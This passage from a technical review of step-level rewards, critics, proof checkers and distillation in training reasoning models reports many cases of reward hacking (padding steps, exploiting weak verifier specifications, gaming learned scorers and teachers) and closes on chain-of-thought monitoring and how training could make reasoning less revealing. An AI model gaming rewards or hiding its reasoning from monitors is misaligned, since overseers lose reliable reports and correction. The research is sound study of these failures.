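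$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}N(T-t)=\frac{N\,T(T-1)}{2}\approx\frac{NT^2}{2}$$

Doubling the length of the chain therefore roughly quadruples the number of tokens the model has to generate. A chain of 20,000 tokens with 64 continuations per token requires about 12.8 billion tokens.

PRM developers use far less compute by sampling continuations only at the end of each step, but the compute still grows with the square of the chain's length if steps stay the same size. With 100 tokens per step and eight continuations from each step, the 20,000-token chain needs about 16 million new tokens, or 800 times its length. A 10,000-token chain needs about 4 million.

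Ko and colleagues studied seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on only 230 problems, with one chain of thought per model and problem. Sampling 64 continuations at each token of these 1,610 chains took 4,047 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors, or more than five months on a single chip.

| Problems | Chains | A100 hours | Hours per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1K (grade school) | 700 | 392 | 0.6 |
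| MATH500 | 700 | 2,087 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 210 | 1,568 | 7.5 |

The AIME figure would have been even higher without limits of 8,192 tokens on each original chain and 4,096 on each continuation. The team also stopped sampling from a chain once the success rate had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row.

Testing fewer points misses many sharp drops in the success rate. When the team compared rates only every four tokens, they found 40.7% of the drops, because the rate often fell and recovered in between. Sampling fewer continuations makes each estimate noisier. If the true success rate is one half, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 64 continuations and 18 with eight, so a small sample can easily hide a real drop or produce a false one.

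A developer building a training set for a PRM generates the continuations once. Using fresh continuations as the reward would require generating them for every rollout, and generation already uses more compute than any other part of the training loop.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs

DeepSeek tried a PRM early in the development of R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

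1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. A proof divides into lines, but a chain of thought also contains plans, doubts, restarts and half-finished ideas.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
3. A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking. Retraining it to fix the flaws takes more computing power and complicates the whole training process.

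DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning to be small compared with the extra computation. It published no measurements from this trial, so outsiders cannot tell which of the three problems mattered most. DeepSeek also cautioned that its failure does not prove the approach can't work.

DeepSeek's experience with another learned scorer supports the third reason. In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. However, that model scored only the final summary a user would read, not the reasoning before it.

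### How summing step scores goes wrong

Some of the hacking comes from how developers turn scores into advantages. Reinforcement learning traditionally values an action by the sum of all later rewards. Suppose one rollout has 20 steps that each score 0.8, and another has five steps that each score 0.9. The first totals 16 and the second 4.5, so training favours the longer rollout even though its steps are weaker, and the policy can raise its reward by padding its answers with extra steps.

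Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. If *w* is the step with the lowest score *r*, the value of step *t* in a rollout of *n* steps is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

and the advantage is this value minus a baseline from the other rollouts. The long rollout in the example now gets 0.8 and the short one 0.9. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so padding no longer pays. An average would remove this incentive too, but it would let good steps hide a bad one. Nineteen steps at 0.9 and one at 0 average 0.855, which beats five steps at 0.85, although the longer rollout contains a step that the PRM considers certainly wrong.

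The team shows the difference on a real rollout with a wrong answer, in which the first three steps were planning and the other six attempted the solution. With the baseline left out, summing gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and every solution step a negative one. A policy trained this way learned to plan without solving the problem. Taking the minimum instead made all nine advantages negative, between −0.05 and −0.32, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect step.

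The experiments used policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training with summed scores collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum score instead, policies trained on the PRM alone performed about as well as those trained on outcome rewards, after 30% as many training steps. The best 7-billion-parameter model was trained with the PRM and with answer checks on 10% of its problems, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

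But the minimum also favors rollouts with fewer steps, because they have fewer chances of a low score. Cheng and colleagues saw policies put the whole answer in one step or write no steps at all. They changed the baseline to discourage one-step answers.

Step rewards can distort a model's written reasoning even when no neural network assigns them. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and gave credit for each calculation that matched a reference solution. Accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for outcome rewards. But on a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the chains were logically well formed, compared with 40% after outcome training. The chains also strayed further from the reference length than those from outcome training, despite a penalty for excess steps. Mixing 90% step reward with 10% outcome reward gave 61.1%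 accuracy and 60% well-formed chains, although 45 problems are too few to measure the share of well-formed chains precisely.

### Penalising only from the first error

More recent methods give the PRM a smaller role. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it only to find the first error in a wrong rollout, the task that ProcessBench measures. Of 3,000 wrong rollouts from training, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average 34% of a rollout's steps came before the first error.

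The method gives a correct rollout the usual reward of 1. In a wrong rollout, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The software then subtracts the group's average reward, which it computes by averaging over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts.

Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and that the first third of each earns the partial reward. The average reward is about 0.17, so the good openings get an advantage of +0.33 and the tokens after them get −0.17. GRPO would learn nothing from this group. If one of the eight is correct, its tokens get +0.73, the good openings of the other seven get +0.23, and the rest get −0.27. If six are correct, the average rises to 0.79 and even a good opening in a wrong rollout gets −0.29. For stronger models, the team therefore sets negative advantages on good openings to zero.

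The first version of this method also led to reward hacking. The policy numbered its own steps, and it learned to split its work into many tiny steps so that more text would come before the first error. Liu and colleagues then withheld the reward from the end of each good opening, over a stretch as long as the problem statement. The number of steps fell substantially.

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. "Mixed scores" refers to an earlier method that adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward.

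| Policy | GRPO | Mixed scores | First-error method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, already instruction-tuned | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The gains over GRPO are 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM made each training step only about 1.1 times as long. The mixed scores did worse than GRPO on all three models, so using step scores badly can be worse than not using them.

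Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with depth under outcome rewards but only about linearly under their rewards. The gains in practice are small, which suggests that ordinary mathematics problems are far from this extreme case.

In a preliminary experiment, 32 attempts all failed on 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, but continuing from the good openings of those failures produced at least one correct answer. This allowed up to 1,024 further attempts per problem, so some of the successes may come just from the extra attempts.

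### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only for groups in which every rollout is wrong. If at least one rollout is correct, it uses ordinary GRPO without the step scores. The method matters most on hard problems, where all rollouts fail more often. For a 7-billion-parameter model, all rollouts failed on 41.7% of MATH problems and 79.2% of problems in a harder set. One pass of GRPO over the data lowered these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

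In a group of failures, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The software subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or stretching all the scores in a group equally brings no advantage, but their proof does not cover padding. If scores are positive, a rollout with more steps than the others in its group still gets larger sums for its early steps.

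Their comparison with an ungated PRM gives some of the clearest evidence of hacking. When the product of the step scores replaced the answer check, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% for GRPO. Adding the gate to the same reward raised the score to 71.0%. The gap was much smaller at 7 billion parameters, where the ungated model scored 92.0% and GRPO 92.3%.

The team also had a second PRM score both policies' outputs on hard problems. The ungated policy averaged 0.51 from the PRM used to train it but 0.03 from the second. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two PRMs. Both policies solved less than 2% of these problems, so the ungated policy had mainly learned to get high scores from the PRM it was trained with.

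Agrawal and colleagues report average relative improvements over GRPO of about 20% and 12% for the two model sizes. In percentage points, the average over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 for the smaller model (from 24.8% to 27.8%) and by 1.6 for the larger (from 42.0% to 43.6%). More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, a set of competition problems. The larger model's rise on AIME, from 6.67% to 10.00%, amounts to one more problem solved out of 30. Dr. GRPO, a variant that differs from GRPO only in how it normalises the update, averaged 26.6% on the smaller model, achieving more than half of the gain without a PRM.

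### Training a step checker from outcome labels

Fan and colleagues address the cost of labels instead. Their method, TIPS, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to check solutions. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique, marks each step as right or wrong, and judges whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if this final verdict is right and 0 otherwise, so training needs no labels for individual steps. If checking the steps carefully leads to better verdicts, GRPO should reinforce it. Outcome rewards improve ordinary reasoning in the same indirect way.

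Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the F1 score of a 4-billion-parameter thinking model (one that already writes long chains of thought) from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. That score is higher than those of the 72-billion-parameter PRM and GPT-5.4-Instruct, and slightly below o1-mini's. A version that does not write long chains rose from 63.8 to 77.7. When the researchers removed the critique and asked only for labels, the same training added 0.7 points.

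The team offers a partial explanation from information theory. Let *Z* be the critique, *Y* the true step labels, *D* whether the solution is correct and *R* what the model represents internally before it writes anything. If the verdict is wrong with probability *P*ₑ, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the critique contains about the steps. The terms on the right are the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty corresponding to the error rate, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

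Suppose that half of the solutions are correct, the model has no prior information about which ones, the step labels determine whether a solution is correct, and 10% of verdicts are wrong. The critique must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps. This guarantee is weak because pointing to one of ten steps, or to none, can take about 3.5 bits, while the bound cannot exceed the one bit needed to state whether an error exists. The evidence that TIPS learns to locate errors therefore comes from its ProcessBench score, not from the theorem.

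A model can also get better at verdicts without getting much better at finding the wrong step. One older 7-billion-parameter model kept improving its verdicts while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, probably because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. On tool-use tasks, the 4-billion-parameter thinking model gained only 5.4 points in locating the first error. Failures on these tasks often come from a missing action, so there is no wrong step to find.

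Better error detection also did little to help the checker choose correct answers. Fan and colleagues had it choose among eight answers to each problem on five benchmarks. The trained model chose correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the same model before training and 67.8% for a majority vote. The main experiments did not use the checker to train a policy, so its effect as a reward is unknown. It would also be slower than an ordinary PRM, because it writes a critique of every rollout. Even the version without long chains wrote about 1,800 tokens per solution.

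Jia and colleagues pursue the same goal with a scorer that writes nothing. It estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the text up to step *t* contains an error, then combines the estimates for all the steps as

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

where a small α gives the most suspicious point the most weight. Training compares this combined estimate with the correctness of the final answer. Simply taking the largest *p*ₜ had failed, because the complete text was enough to predict the outcome, and the scorer learned to give a meaningless constant everywhere else.

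### Whether it works on very large models

None of these training experiments used a policy larger than 8 billion parameters, and R1-Zero was more than 80 times that size. The largest PRM in the ProcessBench comparison has 72 billion parameters, but ProcessBench measures how well a PRM finds errors, not what a policy would learn from it.

Results on small models can overstate or understate how much step rewards would help large ones. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. Substantial gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A step reward might help a small model mainly because that model rarely succeeds on its own. But a large model attempts harder problems, where more groups fail completely and step scores could help more.

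PRMs are also least reliable on harder problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but that it gave low scores to many correct solutions to harder problems. The PRM has to improve as the policy does, which requires the retraining that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

Long chains of thought often contain mistakes that the model later corrects. If the rollout still ended in a wrong answer, a rule that penalises everything after the first error would penalise the correction too. Liu and colleagues worked with neatly numbered steps, which are quite unlike the meandering text of R1-Zero.

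Large developers publish few details of their rewards, so some may use step scores without saying so. Microsoft lists no reward for individual steps among those it used to train MAI-Thinking-1's science and mathematics specialist.

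## Critics, proof checkers and teacher models as sources of finer feedback

Developers can also give different parts of a rollout different credit without training a model to judge steps. PPO's critic predicts how likely a half-finished attempt is to succeed, so it can be used to reward a token that raises that probability. In formal mathematics, a proof checker examines every step of a proof. If a better model already exists, it can score each token the model in training writes.

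### How a critic assigns credit

The expected reward that a critic predicts is called the value. With right-or-wrong rewards, it is the probability of success. Let *V*ₜ be the prediction just before token *t*, and let the actual reward *R* stand in for the prediction after the last token. PPO computes each token's advantage with a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad V_{T+1}=R$$

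The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token gets only the change in value that it caused. Suppose a good idea raises the value from 0.3 to 0.8, a later mistake lowers it to 0.1, and the answer is wrong. The idea gets +0.5 and the mistake −0.7, while GRPO would penalise both equally. At λ = 1, the sum reduces to *R* − *V*ₜ, so the idea gets −0.3 and the mistake −0.8. The critic then serves only as a baseline, and good steps in a failed rollout still lose probability.

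A lower λ makes credit assignment more precise and less noisy, but it passes the critic's errors directly into the update. Researchers call this reliance on the critic's predictions bootstrapping.

Critics also require a lot of memory and training. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter model's critic at 112 gigabytes, including the data its optimizer stores. At the same memory per parameter, a critic as large as DeepSeek-V3 would need almost 11 terabytes. A critic also has to be reasonably accurate before its feedback is useful. For one run, *T1* (2026), a project on agents that work in a computer terminal, made a full training pass over a dataset just to prepare the critic, and discarded the policy from that pass.

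### Why critics fail on long chains

Ordinary PPO breaks down on long chains of thought. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found that a policy's outputs soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two common practices.

Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which was trained to score only complete responses and gives unfinished text low scores. The predicted value therefore rises as the text gets longer, whatever it contains. This gives early tokens undeserved positive advantages, and the policy drifts towards short answers.

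Developers also tend to set λ to 0.95 when they compute the critic's training targets. The final reward then reaches a token *n* places before the end with a weight of 0.95ⁿ. This weight is 0.6% at 100 tokens and almost zero at 1,000, so the critic learns almost nothing about the start of a long chain. Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on outputs from a fixed policy, then used λ = 1 for its targets while keeping 0.95 for the policy's advantages. The score on AIME problems rose from 5.6% to 49.0%.

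*VAPO* (2025) adopted both fixes. It also set the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(α*H*), where *H* is the rollout length. The final result then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's advantage, or 14% when α is 0.5, however long the rollout is.

Setting λ to 1 for the targets has a drawback of its own, because every token in a rollout then has the same target, *R*. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, show that the critic's error on one rollout splits into two parts:

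$$\frac1T\sum_{t}(V_t-R)^2=(\bar V-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t (V_t-\bar V)^2$$

where V̄ is the average prediction. The last term penalises any variation within the rollout, even though the true chance of success may jump at a decisive step. Neighbouring tokens also share nearly all their context, so thousands of almost identical updates push their predictions together. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat where repeated sampling showed sharp changes.

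With unlimited rollouts, the prediction with the lowest error would still be the true chance of success at each point, so the critic's flat predictions come from learning on limited, noisy data. To address this, Li and colleagues train the critic on only three well-separated positions per response. This cut its error by 36% at the point 30% of the way through a response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, and also improved the policies trained with it.

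### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

VinePPO drops the critic and estimates the value of a partial solution by sampling continuations, as Math-Shepherd does to label steps. By default, the policy generates nine continuations from the end of each step. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The value estimates are noisy but unbiased, so their errors average out over many updates, unlike a critic's systematic errors.

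Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the value estimates of PPO and VinePPO against values from 256 continuations. PPO's critic scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, but for most of the training run it picked the best of five possible next steps little more often than chance. A critic can get a high score by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which does not help it compare two steps in the same solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the text was less like its training data, while VinePPO's errors shrank.

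Sampling continuations made each training iteration up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time on the small model and two thirds on the large one. However, the solutions to these grade-school and MATH problems were short, and the computation needed for continuations grows with the square of the chain's length.

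### When a critic beats a group average

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs at the company Scale AI, 96 of them with language models. They asked how closely each method's update points in the ideal direction, the one that an unlimited number of rollouts would give. For a batch of *B* rollouts, the similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two directions) is roughly

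$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where ν measures the noise in the update and *c* is the similarity that remains once the noise has averaged out. A critic lowers ν, but its bias can lower *c* as well.

If a PPO setup has *c* = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a GRPO setup has *c* = 1 and ν = 1,000, then with 10 rollouts PPO's similarity is 0.24 and GRPO's is 0.10. With 10,000 rollouts, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95. The two are equal at 1,500 rollouts. A larger batch reduces noise, as the critic does, but it can't remove the critic's bias.

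The experiments covered two simulated control tasks (balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run), mathematics problems, and agents that work in a computer terminal. The table shows the batch size at which GRPO matched PPO. A small α means that PPO relies heavily on its critic.

| Task | Longest rollout | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
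| Pendulum | 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | level at 65,536 | level at 65,536 |
| Runner | 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | level from 16,384 | PPO ahead throughout the largest batches |
| Runner | 200 actions | level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 tokens | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | level from 1,024 | level from 256 |
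| Terminal | 65,536 tokens | not tested | level at 2,048 | level at 2,048 |

PPO outperformed GRPO at small batch sizes in every setting except the shortest pendulum task, by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points in mathematics and by up to 5.9 points on terminal tasks. GRPO generally needed larger batches as rollouts got longer and tasks harder. Lengthening the rollouts 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, multiplied GRPO's noise ν by 41 in the pendulum task and by 28 in the running task. This fits the rough calculation that the number of rollouts needed to find one decisive step grows in proportion to rollout length.

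Whether PPO or GRPO is the better choice also depends on the compute budget. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per batch matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute.

The language models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and each terminal setup had a single training run. The critics also had information that many developers could not provide, such as a worked solution or the hidden tests for a terminal task. At 512 rollouts per batch, the size used for R1-Zero, GRPO had caught up with the lightest use of a critic in mathematics but was still behind on terminal tasks. The study therefore does not settle whether a critic would have helped with R1-Zero's much longer chains of thought.

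### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A proof starts with the statement to be proved as its goal and applies a series of commands, called tactics, each of which turns a goal into simpler ones or proves it outright. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid and no goal remains unproved.

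An outcome reward from Lean therefore also supervises the process. A lucky guess, like the answer 32 in the volume problem, can't produce an accepted proof. In Wen and colleagues' terms, β is zero because a faulty proof can't earn a reward.

A failed proof still gets a single reward of zero, but Lean also reports where the errors are. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these reports into step rewards. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get one score, and those from the error onwards get a lower one. The method subtracts the group's average outcome from each score and adds the result to the GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. It uses no learned judge, so the policy cannot exploit a judge's mistakes.

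The gains were modest. With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter prover improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, and stayed at about 19% on ProofNet, which covers university mathematics. One reason may be that Lean can check whether a tactic is valid, but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion.

Lean also checks only the proof, not the thousands of tokens of plans and abandoned attempts that a reasoning model may write in ordinary language before its Lean code. Kim and Yun avoided this problem by training provers that write Lean directly, without a chain of thought.

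A proof checker can also accept a useless program if the specification is too weak. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that asks only for a sorted list. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports this kind of reward hacking in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Training raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds an integrity audit that takes priority over the verifier. With it, success on unseen tasks from a Dafny benchmark rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

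### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematics is written only in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to grade proofs. DeepSeek had avoided learned scorers for reasoning in R1, partly because of the resources needed to retrain them, but here it retrained the grader repeatedly as the prover improved.

Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). DeepSeek then used GRPO to train a verifier to list a proof's problems and give it a score *s*′, with a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the human score. A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it listed. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems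 exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The prover writes a proof and then an assessment of it. If both have the required format, its reward is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the prover's own score and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. A prover that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

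As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot. DeepSeek ran many verifications of each new proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm the problems they found, and trained the verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human ones completely.

Experts graded the final model's proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, since the search for each problem began with 64 proofs and 64 verifications of each, or 4,096 verifications before any revision.

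Later projects have used similar methods. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a system from Nvidia's Nemotron models that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, enough for a gold medal, without a formal prover. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a much smaller prover that matches or exceeds DeepSeekMath-V2 when it can revise its work repeatedly. A manual check of some of its proofs found no clear sign that it had learned to exploit the grading model, although that model occasionally gave slightly higher scores than the human grader.

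A proof accepted by a model is never as certain to be correct as one accepted by Lean. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Suppose the readings are independent. If the verifier has a 40% chance of catching a subtle flaw in one reading, it will miss the flaw in all eight only 1.7% of the time. But if it wrongly rejects 5% of good proofs in one reading, it will reject 34% of them over eight.

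DeepSeek's verifier checks for rigour throughout the proof, so a right answer with bad reasoning gets a low score. But it gives only one score for the whole proof, and that score does not cover the model's thinking before it writes the proof.

### Teachers that score every token

On-policy distillation gives feedback on the thinking as well. A student model writes its own rollout, and a fixed teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Training minimises

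$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid q,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid q,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(a\mid q,y_{<t})}\right]$$

where π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher and *a* runs over the vocabulary. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. A cheaper version looks only at the token that the student actually wrote and uses

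$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})$$

as that token's advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the advantage is −2.30.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout is. A teacher model scores every token, so a rollout of 20,000 tokens gets 20,000 numbers, although many are close to zero because the teacher and student mostly agree. The teacher can score the whole text in one pass because the student has already written it. This method also works without a reference answer, and on problems where every attempt fails.

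Training on the student's own text matters because mistakes lead the student into situations that a teacher's model solution never reaches. Song and Zheng (2026) write in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that even a capable teacher can give misleading advice after a student's error. They also write that the version that uses less compute, which scores only the tokens the student wrote, gives little help to alternatives the student almost never writes, because a negative advantage makes a token less likely without indicating what should replace it. Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities across the full vocabulary avoids this problem.

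*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using distillation to combine specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist first learns from worked examples and then trains with GRPO. A single student then generates its own rollouts and learns to match the specialists on them by minimising the reverse KL divergence. The larger of the two resulting models has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to DeepSeek. The method therefore already works at a scale that no published PRM experiment has approached. But the skills that distillation passes on still had to be learned through GRPO, with its credit assignment problems.

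### What a teacher cannot provide

The method needs a teacher that is better than the student in some respect, so it can't by itself improve the best available model. A developer can partly get around this by using a copy of the student as the teacher and giving it extra information, such as the solution.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether distillation teaches a student model to solve new problems. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score on recent AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to its teacher's 39.3%. But given up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the original student could solve every problem that the trained one could, so distillation had made correct answers much more frequent without making any new problems solvable.

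In another run, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher in the same family. Training collapsed, although the loss fell smoothly throughout. By the end, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The teacher had given higher scores to long, repetitive text, perhaps because repetition is easy to predict, and the student learned to produce it, which is a form of reward hacking with the teacher's scores as the reward. Excluding rollouts that hit the length limit reduced the damage and raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points.

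A stronger model may also be a worse teacher. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) found that students improved greatly when their teachers were similar models trained with reinforcement learning, but barely at all with larger teachers that had higher benchmark scores. The larger teachers' strongest corrections were more often to technical content such as digits, while those of the more useful teachers were to the openings of sentences and decisions about how to proceed, which may be easier for a student to act on. Weak students gained much more from distillation if they were first trained on text the teacher had written.

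The evidence on generalisation is mixed. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small teacher by reinforcement learning on artificial problems with 11 to 14 operations, then distilled it into a student. The student achieved 93% to 96% of the teacher's gain on problems of that length, but only 76% to 86% on longer ones.

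The order reversed with 8-billion-parameter models and real mathematics problems. Students nearly matched their teachers on the easier benchmarks. On the harder ones, they scored 8.6 percentage points below the model they had started from, while the teachers, trained by reinforcement learning, had lost 11.4 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because the researchers classed a benchmark as outside the training range only if at least one of these teachers had become worse at it. The students' loss shrank to 3.0 points with a stronger 32-billion-parameter teacher from elsewhere, and disappeared when the researchers combined better teachers with broader training data.

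## What unscored reasoning means for human oversight

Scoring individual steps can speed up learning, but it also affects whether people can tell what a model is doing and why. One safety argument is that developers should score the reasoning, because rewarding only results reinforces any method that earns the reward, including cheating. An opposing argument is that they should leave the chain of thought unscored, because a model trained to reason in approved ways may learn to write what graders like, which would make its reasoning weaker evidence of what it is doing.

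### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), two years before the first reasoning models. They describe a spectrum of machine learning systems. At one end, developers train a whole system on its final results. At the other, they divide the task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning in each part.

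Their argument is partly practical. Long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research offer few results to learn from. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then, but people can judge now whether the work behind it is sound.

A measured result is only a proxy for what people want, and a capable enough system may find ways to raise the measurement without doing the job, for example by tampering with the sensors that record it. Such shortcuts are less likely to develop if people understand the role of each part of the system and developers train each part to fill its role well. A supervisor who reads the reasoning could reject a program that hard-codes the expected outputs, even if it passes weak tests.

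Competition discourages this approach because, as Ought concedes, training a system end to end can almost always improve any single measure of its performance. Ought also concedes that the system's parts soon lose their separate meanings under such training. A long process can also be hard to check, since the combined result of a thousand individually approved steps may be harder to predict than the behavior of a system with one known goal.

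### The case for leaving the chain of thought unscored

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) counters that a model trained with a pure outcome reward gains nothing by making its reasoning look respectable, because the chain of thought affects the reward only by helping the model reach a good answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would discourage in an answer, such as a plan to cheat. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward.

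A monitor is an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious passages. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the text may be informative. The stronger reason is that models need to write out some calculations. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model writes, so a calculation with enough successive steps has to pass through the chain of thought. The weaker reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, but training could remove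 that tendency.

Training can put direct pressure on the reasoning, as when a developer rewards short chains, valid steps or a certain style. The pressure can also be indirect. When training rewards answers that look good to a human or a reward model, the chain of thought may also shift towards looking good, because the same weights produce both. Even fixing the flaws that a monitor finds in training tasks could, over several runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

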